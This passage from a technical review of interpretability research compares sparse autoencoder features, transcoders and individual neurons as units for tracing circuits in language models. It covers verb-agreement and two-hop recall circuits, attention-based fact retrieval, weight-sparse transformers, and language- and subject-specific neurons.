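In the earlier example of six features sharing four neurons, an SAE could detect each feature by the same rule the later layer uses. For a text about insulin, $x = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, only the insulin feature is active, and its direction reproduces $x$ exactly. Researchers could then switch off the insulin feature without affecting the patent-claims feature, even though both use neuron 1.

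The same SAE fails on a French recipe for diabetics, which activates all six features. Each neuron belongs to three of them, so the reconstruction is (3, 3, 3, 3) instead of (1, 1, 1, 1). Trained SAEs also leave a reconstruction error, so a circuit made of features either omits part of the model's computation or includes the error as an extra unit, which Arora and colleagues point out is uninterpretable.

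They also list two faults in the features themselves, splitting and absorption. In a larger SAE, one feature may split into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for medical text might become separate features for heart disease, surgery and drug doses, so the number of "medical features" depends partly on the size of the SAE.

Absorption happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Suppose an SAE has one feature for French text and another for recipes. A French recipe activates both. The penalty on active features favours learning one feature for French recipes that combines the two directions, after which the French feature may no longer activate on recipes. A researcher who switched off the French feature would find that the model still handled French recipes, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need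 to represent French to do so.

### What a transcoder adds

An SAE describes the vector at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how a feature before a feed-forward layer produces a feature after it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so researchers would have to follow all of them to trace this step.

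A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using a wider set of features of which few are active:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{FFN}(x_{\text{in}})$$

Each feature has input and output weights, as a neuron does, so researchers can calculate directly how strongly one feature affects a later one. In 2025, *Circuit Tracing* introduced a replacement model that uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers.

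This freedom can hide steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, and a later layer then produces "Austin", the capital of Texas. A cross-layer transcoder could instead learn a feature that detects "Dallas" and writes "Austin" directly into the later layer. The transcoder would give the correct output with fewer active features, but it would omit the step through Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known, and shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In these models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

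### Features and neurons compared on facts

Chen and colleagues tested whether features are better units than neurons for studying facts. They used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. To switch off a feature, they encoded the model's activations, set that feature to zero, and put the reconstruction back into the model. They then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, as a share of its original value.

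They also measured how easy each unit was to interpret. A language model, GPT-4o mini, predicted when the unit would be active, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activations. The table compares neurons with the features that performed best overall, which came from the residual stream after a feed-forward layer. The neuron figures are calculated from the ratios the team reports.

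| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability after removing all selected units | about 85% | about 45% |
| Fall after removing the top unit | about 60% | about 20% |
| Average interpretability score | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |

The comparison of effects favours features for a reason unrelated to how well they match facts. The residual stream contains the combined output of all earlier layers, so removing one feature from it can undo the effects of many neurons. It is fairer to compare neurons with features from the feed-forward activations. Removing those features lowered the probability by about 10 per cent less than removing the residual-stream features did, but still by far more than removing neurons did. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction also adds the SAE's own error, which may account for part of the drop.

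In another test, the researchers chose facts of five kinds and varied their share of the input from 0 to 100 per cent, keeping the total at 2,591 facts. The features associated with these facts became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were already active at 0 per cent and changed little. But facts of one kind express the same relation, such as a person's employer, in similar words. A feature could pass this test by responding to any sentence about an employer, without distinguishing one person's employer from another's.

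### Measuring a circuit

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need learned features to find small circuits. They treat a circuit as a graph whose nodes are units, such as neurons, and whose edges are the influences between them. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The researchers measured $m$ in the intact model ($M$), with only the circuit working ($C$), with everything except the circuit working ($\overline C$), and with no nodes working ($\varnothing$). They disabled a node by fixing its activation at its average over a dataset.

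$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose $m$ averages 6 in the intact model and 1 with no nodes working. If the circuit alone gives 5.5, its faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives 1.5, the circuit's completeness is 0.5/5, or 0.1, so little of the ability lies outside the circuit.

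Now suppose the model gives 5 without the circuit. Faithfulness is still 0.9, but completeness is 0.8. The circuit is enough to produce the right verb, but other neurons can also produce it without the circuit. An experiment that measured only faithfulness would miss those neurons.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

The researchers scored every node on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. For the scoring, they first used integrated gradients, the attribution method also used to search for knowledge neurons. In this test, circuits were about 100 times smaller before the down projection than after it, and two Gemma-2 models showed a similar difference.

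This is because a neuron's contribution is a single number until the down projection spreads it over thousands of coordinates. A circuit built from those coordinates needs many of them to reproduce the effect of one neuron. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used these output coordinates, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The remaining gap closed when the team switched to RelP, an attribution method that freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on a particular input. Attention keeps its current pattern of weights. The rescaling steps keep their current divisors. In Swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$, the factor $\sigma(z)$ becomes a constant. A node's score is then

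$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the node's activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the paired one. RelP needs to work backwards through the model only once, compared with ten times for the team's version of integrated gradients.

A gated neuron needs a correction because it multiplies two branches. Neuron A in the first section had a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1. With $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ frozen, its activation is $0.88 \times 2 \times 1 = 1.76$. Multiplying each branch's value by its gradient gives 1.76 for each branch, so together they receive 3.52 in credit, twice the neuron's activation. RelP corrects this by halving each branch's credit to 0.88.

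With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A five-token sentence has about 2.3 million possible nodes in this model, so the circuit contains roughly 0.01 per cent of them. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether nouns were singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the last token were mostly in the final layers and responded to the form of the verb.

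The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the nodes in this test are all feed-forward neurons. Attention still operates in every run and can carry information from "secretaries" to the end of the sentence. A small set of neurons may also be hard to interpret. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections as well, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to hold faithfulness above 80 per cent.

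These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Arora's team compared how many units a circuit needs, while Chen's team also compared how well a language model could predict each unit's activity. Circuits made of neurons may be as small as circuits made of features, even if individual neurons are harder to describe.

A further experiment illustrates the problem with descriptions. The researchers gave the tuned version of Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. One neuron in layer 21 scored higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. An automatic system, working from the texts that activated the neuron, had described it as responding to the word "and" before lists, which gives no hint of its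 role in arithmetic. The researchers also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which isn't useful for writing a sum in decimal digits, and found none that did much better than chance.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to trace how the model answers a question that requires two facts: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had already studied this kind of question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a cross-layer transcoder.

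They first excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many token positions. They then kept the neurons responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mostly Houston; various places in Texas |
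| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | One responds to words ending in "un" |

The name "Dallas" activates neurons for places in Texas, which then activate neurons for Texas itself. The words "capital" and "state" activate their own groups of neurons, and then neurons for saying a capital activate. The last group, just before the output, raises the score of "Austin". The word "Texas" is not in the question, so the Texas neurons represent a step that the model works out internally.

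To test this account, the researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and observing the new answer. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is good evidence that the group affects which state the model uses, separately from the instruction to name a capital. However, the largest multipliers push neurons well outside their normal range, so the size of such effects is weak evidence of how the neurons work in ordinary text.

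A single neuron in layer 23, from the group for saying a capital, had a similar role in other questions. The researchers multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. For most questions, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Since the same neuron matters for many states, its role is probably to help the model answer with a capital, not to store which city is the capital of which state.

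The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found, although the two teams studied different models and different units. This agreement is encouraging, but the second team already knew the categories when it chose 23 neurons by hand, and its explanation leaves out the other 234. The steering results are therefore stronger evidence than the matching names. The neuron circuit is also a useful check on the transcoder, because it involves no learned features that could alter the computation. In any case, the known fault of cross-layer transcoders is that they remove intermediate steps, which would not explain why Lindsey's team found an intermediate step.

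### How attention retrieves a fact

Even a complete list of the neurons involved in a fact would not show how the information reaches the answer. Only attention can move information about "Dallas" to the end of the question. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this path in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

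They blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject.

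To see what the subject's vector contained by then, the researchers multiplied it by the model's final matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the contributions of ten successive early feed-forward layers lowered this share by about 88 per cent, while removing those of attention layers lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

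This agrees with the idea from causal tracing that feed-forward layers add stored properties to the subject's vector. Some of the added information is only loosely associated with the subject. For example, the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A word counts towards the share if it appears in the retrieved passages, whether or not it reflects a fact about the subject.

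Attention then extracts the answer. For 68.2 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's contribution at the last token had the right answer as its highest-scoring word, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the top entry.

Some of the knowledge may be in the attention weights themselves. Let $E$ contain a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and let $W_{VO}$ be the matrix that determines what one attention head writes when it attends to a token. Then

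$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

is a table with a row and a column for every token. It approximates how much attending to one token raises the score of another. For 30.2 per cent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among its ten highest entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these associations were spread over 150 heads, some of which contained hundreds. The table uses the tokens' initial vectors, while a real head receives vectors that earlier layers have changed, so it is only a rough guide to what the heads do.

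A model can therefore fail to output a fact for several reasons: the early layers don't add it to the subject's vector, attention doesn't carry it to the last token, or a later layer makes another word more likely. An ablation anywhere along this path would lower the probability of the answer.

The roles of feed-forward and attention layers also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important for recall in GPT-type models, but finds that recall depends more on attention in Qwen-type models. Searching only feed-forward neurons may therefore miss more of the relevant knowledge in Qwen than in GPT-2.

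### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also try to make a model's circuits simpler during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

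The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a target with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

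One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes it.

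A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. A nested list with two opening brackets gives an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a flat list with one opening bracket gives over 10. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure outside the original task is stronger evidence for an explanation than matching the model's output on the task used to find it.

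*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao's team has not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some of the nodes involved in more complex tasks are also polysemantic.

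Searching for a small circuit can produce a misleading one. In February 2026, a researcher repeated the experiments on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller, readable circuits. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". An algorithm that can select from thousands of nodes may find a combination that gives the desired answer even if the intact model never uses it that way.

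The researcher also tested sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should match the first. During the search, one name was always male and the other always female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The intact model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many circuits found in repeated searches got nearly all of these sentences wrong. In other circuits, nodes responded to different things before and after the rest of the model was switched off.

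Gao and colleagues set unused nodes to their average values. These searches set them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. They also reveal a limit of faithfulness as Arora's team defines it: the measure compares outputs, so a circuit can score 1 while reaching the answer in a different way from the full model. Choosing neurons by attribution makes this less likely than searching directly for the best output, but only tests on new kinds of input can rule it out.

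### One task at a time

Each of these circuits explains a narrow behaviour, such as verb agreement, one type of question about capitals, or closing a quotation mark, and none covers a whole field of knowledge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* may come closest, since its examples include medical diagnosis. But its method traces the model's computation on particular prompts, so a circuit for one diagnosis doesn't show which units the model uses for the rest of medicine.

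To map a model's knowledge of a field, researchers would need to trace many questions and compare the circuits. Simply combining the circuits would not be enough, as the capitals example shows. The neuron in layer 23 would appear in the circuits for many states, but it seems to help produce a capital, and the knowledge that distinguishes Texas from Ohio must come from elsewhere. In medicine, the units that recur most often might likewise handle the form of a diagnosis or an exam answer, while the units for a particular disease might appear in only a few circuits.

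## Neurons for languages, code and school subjects

To study a whole domain without tracing thousands of circuits, researchers usually compare how active each neuron is on different kinds of text, then switch off the neurons that are more active on one kind. This has worked best for languages. Some models have sets of neurons that they need for Chinese and hardly use for English. Researchers using the same method have found nothing as clear for school subjects such as biology or history, and they disagree about why.

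### Scoring neurons by entropy

Gurnee and colleagues studied individual French neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched whole models for neurons of this kind with a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. Let $p_i^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $i$ is active. The score rescales these shares so that they add up to one, then takes their entropy:

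$$q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_{k'} p_i^{k'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \log q_i^k$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is active equally often in all of them. In gated models, the team counted a neuron as active whenever its gate branch was above zero, so some neurons it counted may have contributed almost nothing.

If a neuron is active on 60 per cent of French tokens, 10 per cent of Spanish tokens and 5 per cent each of English and Chinese tokens, its shares rescaled to sum to 1 are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which gives an entropy of 0.82. A neuron equally active in all four languages would score 1.39. But a neuron active on only 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 per cent of the tokens also scores 0.82, although it hardly ever fires. The team therefore selected about 1 per cent of neurons by low entropy and required each one to be active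 on a large share of tokens in at least one language (at least 51.5 per cent in Llama 2 70B). This excludes neurons for particular words or topics within a language, which fire on far fewer tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to programming languages, warns that the result depends heavily on such thresholds.

In Llama 2 70B, the search returned about 23,000 neurons. Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 each, while English had only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer dedicated neurons for its dominant language. Alternatively, the model may use its English neurons for other languages too, which would give them high entropy and exclude them from the selection. Most of the selected neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer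 had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's quality rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 10. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The neuron sets were less specific to a single language when the languages were related. The rating for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

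The team also raised the activations of each language's neurons to their usual average. The model then answered 99 per cent of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40 per cent, while the quality rating rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. These neurons therefore seem to affect which language the model writes in more than how well it can answer.

### Active for a language but not needed for it

Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that a neuron should count as language-specific only if the model needs it for that language. Their method distributes the model's output score backwards through the layers, giving each neuron a share called its relevance. For each language, they use kurtosis to select neurons whose relevance is very high on a few texts and low on most. This choice is debatable because a neuron for a topic that a few of the texts cover would show the same pattern.

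To test the selected neurons, they zero them and measure the fall in the model's score for the target language, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$, and the largest fall in any other language, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$. With $S$ as the original score in the target language, they compute

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

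and count any improvement as a fall of zero. The table shows some of their results for Llama 2 7B on one multiple-choice test per language, in per cent.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
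| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Random, as a control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons that CRANE chose lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, so $R$ is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40. It also lowered the English score by 10.6 points, so $P$ is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58. Combining $R$ and $P$ gives 0.47. Removing the neurons that LAPE chose had almost no effect on any of the tests.

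The apparent conflict with the earlier results may come from the different tests. Tang's team measured how well the model wrote and predicted text, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick an option. A model might lose its ability to write good Vietnamese and still understand the question. Le and Li also asked for free-form answers and again found little effect from the LAPE neurons. However, the intact 7B model scored only about 2 out of 10 in Chinese and Vietnamese, so its scores had little room to fall.

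CRANE's results are mixed. Disabling the neurons it selected for Vietnamese lowered English scores almost as much as disabling those it selected for English (10.6 against 11.0 points). For Chinese, disabling random neurons did more damage than disabling the selected ones, contrary to the paper's claim that CRANE consistently outperforms both alternatives. The intact model scored only about ten points above chance on the Chinese test, which has four options per question. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a neuron active for a language is necessary for it, but it covers three languages and one model family, and it doesn't isolate neurons that are necessary for one language alone.

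### The domain share

Armstrong and colleagues also choose neurons by activity, but they apply the same method to both languages and school subjects. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One set of domains was English encyclopedia articles, Python code, Spanish and Chinese, with 96 segments of 512 tokens each. The other set covered quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science, using about 1,000 exam questions, all in English.

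Let $M_{d,n}$ be the average absolute activation of neuron $n$ over all tokens in domain $d$. The neuron's domain share is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.2 on English, 1.3 on code, 0.1 on Spanish and 0.4 on Chinese. The total is 2.0, so its share for code is 65 per cent. A neuron with no preference among the four domains has a share of 25 per cent for each. To pass the team's main threshold of 60 per cent, a neuron must be 4.5 times as active on one domain as on the average of the other three.

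Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed this threshold for one of the languages or code. No neuron in any of the three models passed it for a school subject, and for 99 per cent of neurons the highest share was at most 38.8 per cent. Those neurons were less than twice as active on the subject that activated them most as they were, on average, on the others. Yet the probe described in the first section distinguished the subjects with over 85 per cent accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from differences between datasets, because all the elementary science questions came from two datasets that supplied no questions for the other groups.

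The threshold is harder to pass for a subject than for a language, for two reasons. The first is that the average covers every token. Nearly every token in a Chinese passage is Chinese, whereas a biomedical question consists largely of words such as "which", "of" and "the". Suppose medical terms make up 5 per cent of the tokens in biomedical questions, and a neuron has an activation of 2 on those terms and 0.05 on everything else. Its activation averages 0.1475 on biomedicine and 0.05 on each other subject. Its share is therefore just under 50 per cent, so it fails the test even though it is 40 times as active on medical terms as on other words.

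The second reason is that the subjects overlap. Both the biomedical and the elementary science groups contain biology. A neuron that responded only to biology, and equally strongly in both groups, would have a 50 per cent share for each, below the 60 per cent threshold. The absence of neurons that pass the threshold is therefore weaker evidence against subject neurons than it appears.

### Removing the neurons

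After excluding the most active neurons overall, the team ranked neurons by their share of activity in each domain and set the top 2 per cent to zero, which was 9,175 neurons per domain in Mistral-7B. They measured the damage in all four domains relative to random ablation and arranged the results in a damage matrix, with a row for each set of neurons removed and a column for each domain tested. If each set is necessary only for its own domain, the large values lie on the diagonal.

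They did for languages and code. Damage here means the rise in loss, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a 60% share | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the target domain | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to the other domains | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

The smallest average increase in loss on the diagonal, 1.82 nats, multiplies perplexity by about 6, and the largest multiplies it by 29. Removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral-7B raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and its loss on English by only 0.013. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.4 nats, so the model had practically lost the ability to predict Chinese.

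These results are much clearer than CRANE's, and sampling error could not plausibly explain them. Some of the paper's other evidence adds less. It reports ratios of up to 595 to 1 between damage on and off the diagonal, but such ratios mean little when the off-diagonal damage is close to zero. Ranking neurons by share also nearly guarantees that the sets barely overlap, because a neuron can't have a very high share for two domains at once, so the tiny overlap adds little support to the paper's claim of separate structures. The sets for school subjects hardly overlapped either.

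According to the paper's introduction, 2 per cent of neurons account for about 94 per cent of the maximum damage across all four domains and all three models, but the results section gives an average of 72 per cent. The higher figure is close to that for Chinese in Mistral-7B, the most extreme case, so 72 per cent is the better summary. The paper also concludes that larger models depend more on such neurons, but it compares one model from each of three families, which differ in training data as well as size.

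The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while those for English and code were spread more evenly. If neurons just before the output raise the scores of Chinese characters, the model would need them to write Chinese even if it stored its knowledge of China or medicine elsewhere.

### How different are the school subjects?

Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for school subjects as flat, but their numbers don't quite support this. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points more than random ablation did, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by 3 to 8 points. They say the damage to the target subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to the others. But in the model where the damage to other subjects averaged 3.1 points, the damage to the target subject averaged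 at least 12.1 points, or 3.9 times as much.

This is some evidence that the models need particular neurons more for one subject than for others, but it is weaker than the evidence for languages because the pattern varied between models. Removing the elementary science neurons also hurt performance in every subject, which suggests that the set included general-purpose neurons. The team doesn't describe using separate questions to choose the neurons and to test the effect of removing them. If the questions were the same, some of the extra damage may reflect those particular questions rather than the subject.

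The two levels are also hard to compare because the team measured damage differently. For languages they used the loss on every token of a passage, which can rise by many nats. For subjects they used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can't fall far below guessing. A model that could no longer predict medical terms in a textbook might still choose the right option in an exam, so accuracy would miss the damage. A fairer comparison would use the same measure for both, either loss on ordinary passages about biology, history and mathematics or accuracy on exam questions in Chinese and Spanish. The experiment shows strong separation between languages and weak, uneven separation between subjects, but the size of the gap partly depends on the difference in measures.

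### Code neurons and mathematics

The first section used Llama's code neurons to show why an ablation needs a random control. The team ran the same test on all three models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to random ablation, in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
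| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

With only 150 problems, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the Spanish results could be due to chance. The effect of the code neurons is at least three standard errors in every model, so it is probably real. In Llama, however, the English neurons also mattered, and the Chinese ones may have, so mathematics isn't linked only to code in that model.

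Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Chinese neurons matter for mathematics only if a model's Chinese training text contained a lot of mathematics. They assume how much each model saw rather than measuring it. Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, would be the most likely of the three models to have seen a lot of mathematics in Chinese, yet the effect in Qwen2.5 was only −1.3 points.

If code and mathematics depend on a shared skill, it may be tracking variables, whose values change from step to step in both short Python programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. A neuron that tracks these values would be more active on code than on encyclopedia articles or Spanish sentences. Because a neuron's label depends on which domains the researchers compared, and mathematics wasn't one of them, the search would label this one a code neuron.

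### Does the training text explain the difference?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models form separate sets of neurons "where and only where" different kinds of training text already use mostly different tokens. Chinese and English passages have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights that training on English does not. Questions about cells and about equations share most of their words, so they change many of the same weights in training.

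The team didn't train a model to test this. One test would be to train two small models on the same text, but give the biology passages their own copy of the vocabulary in one of them. If separate tokens are the cause, strong biology neurons should appear only in that model.

Some evidence from other experiments supports the explanation. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used LAPE to find neurons for several languages in Llama and Gemma models, then converted the same sentences to the Latin alphabet. The two versions of Hindi gave nearly separate sets of neurons, whereas neurons that represented Hindi as a language should have responded to both. Across the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the overlap between the two versions was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap with English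 was close to zero.

The larger models could translate the converted text fairly well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the difference. Shuffling the words within each sentence left most of the selected neurons unchanged, especially for languages with their own scripts. Many "language neurons" thus seem to respond to the written form of words, as the explanation predicts. Tang's team had found hints of this in 2024. Chinese and Japanese, which share some characters, also shared about a quarter of their neurons. Without its neurons for simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in traditional characters mixed with English.

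The word "only" is harder to defend. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found separate sets of neurons for different kinds of reasoning, including two kinds that rely on ordinary English. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and code, while a physical reasoning task might be to judge whether a calm lake or ploughed earth reflects more sunlight.

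Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The team estimated each neuron's effect on the answer with a gradient method similar to RelP. They took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest effects on one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in each pair, and tested the model on another task.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
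|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing the activations with zero or with their average gave similar results. Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention materials, and this could explain some of the overlap between their neurons. But GPT-2 can represent these words and can't solve the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues also found that the similarity of the prompts did not fully account for the overlap.

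These domains are kinds of reasoning, so the results are consistent with the weak separation between school subjects. Questions about cells and questions about history may need a similar mix of recalled facts, grammar and arithmetic. If a model organises its neurons by the kind of computation, as these results suggest, a search by subject would find little even if many neurons were highly specialised. Arithmetic and code tasks also shared many more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did, which supports the link between code and mathematics.

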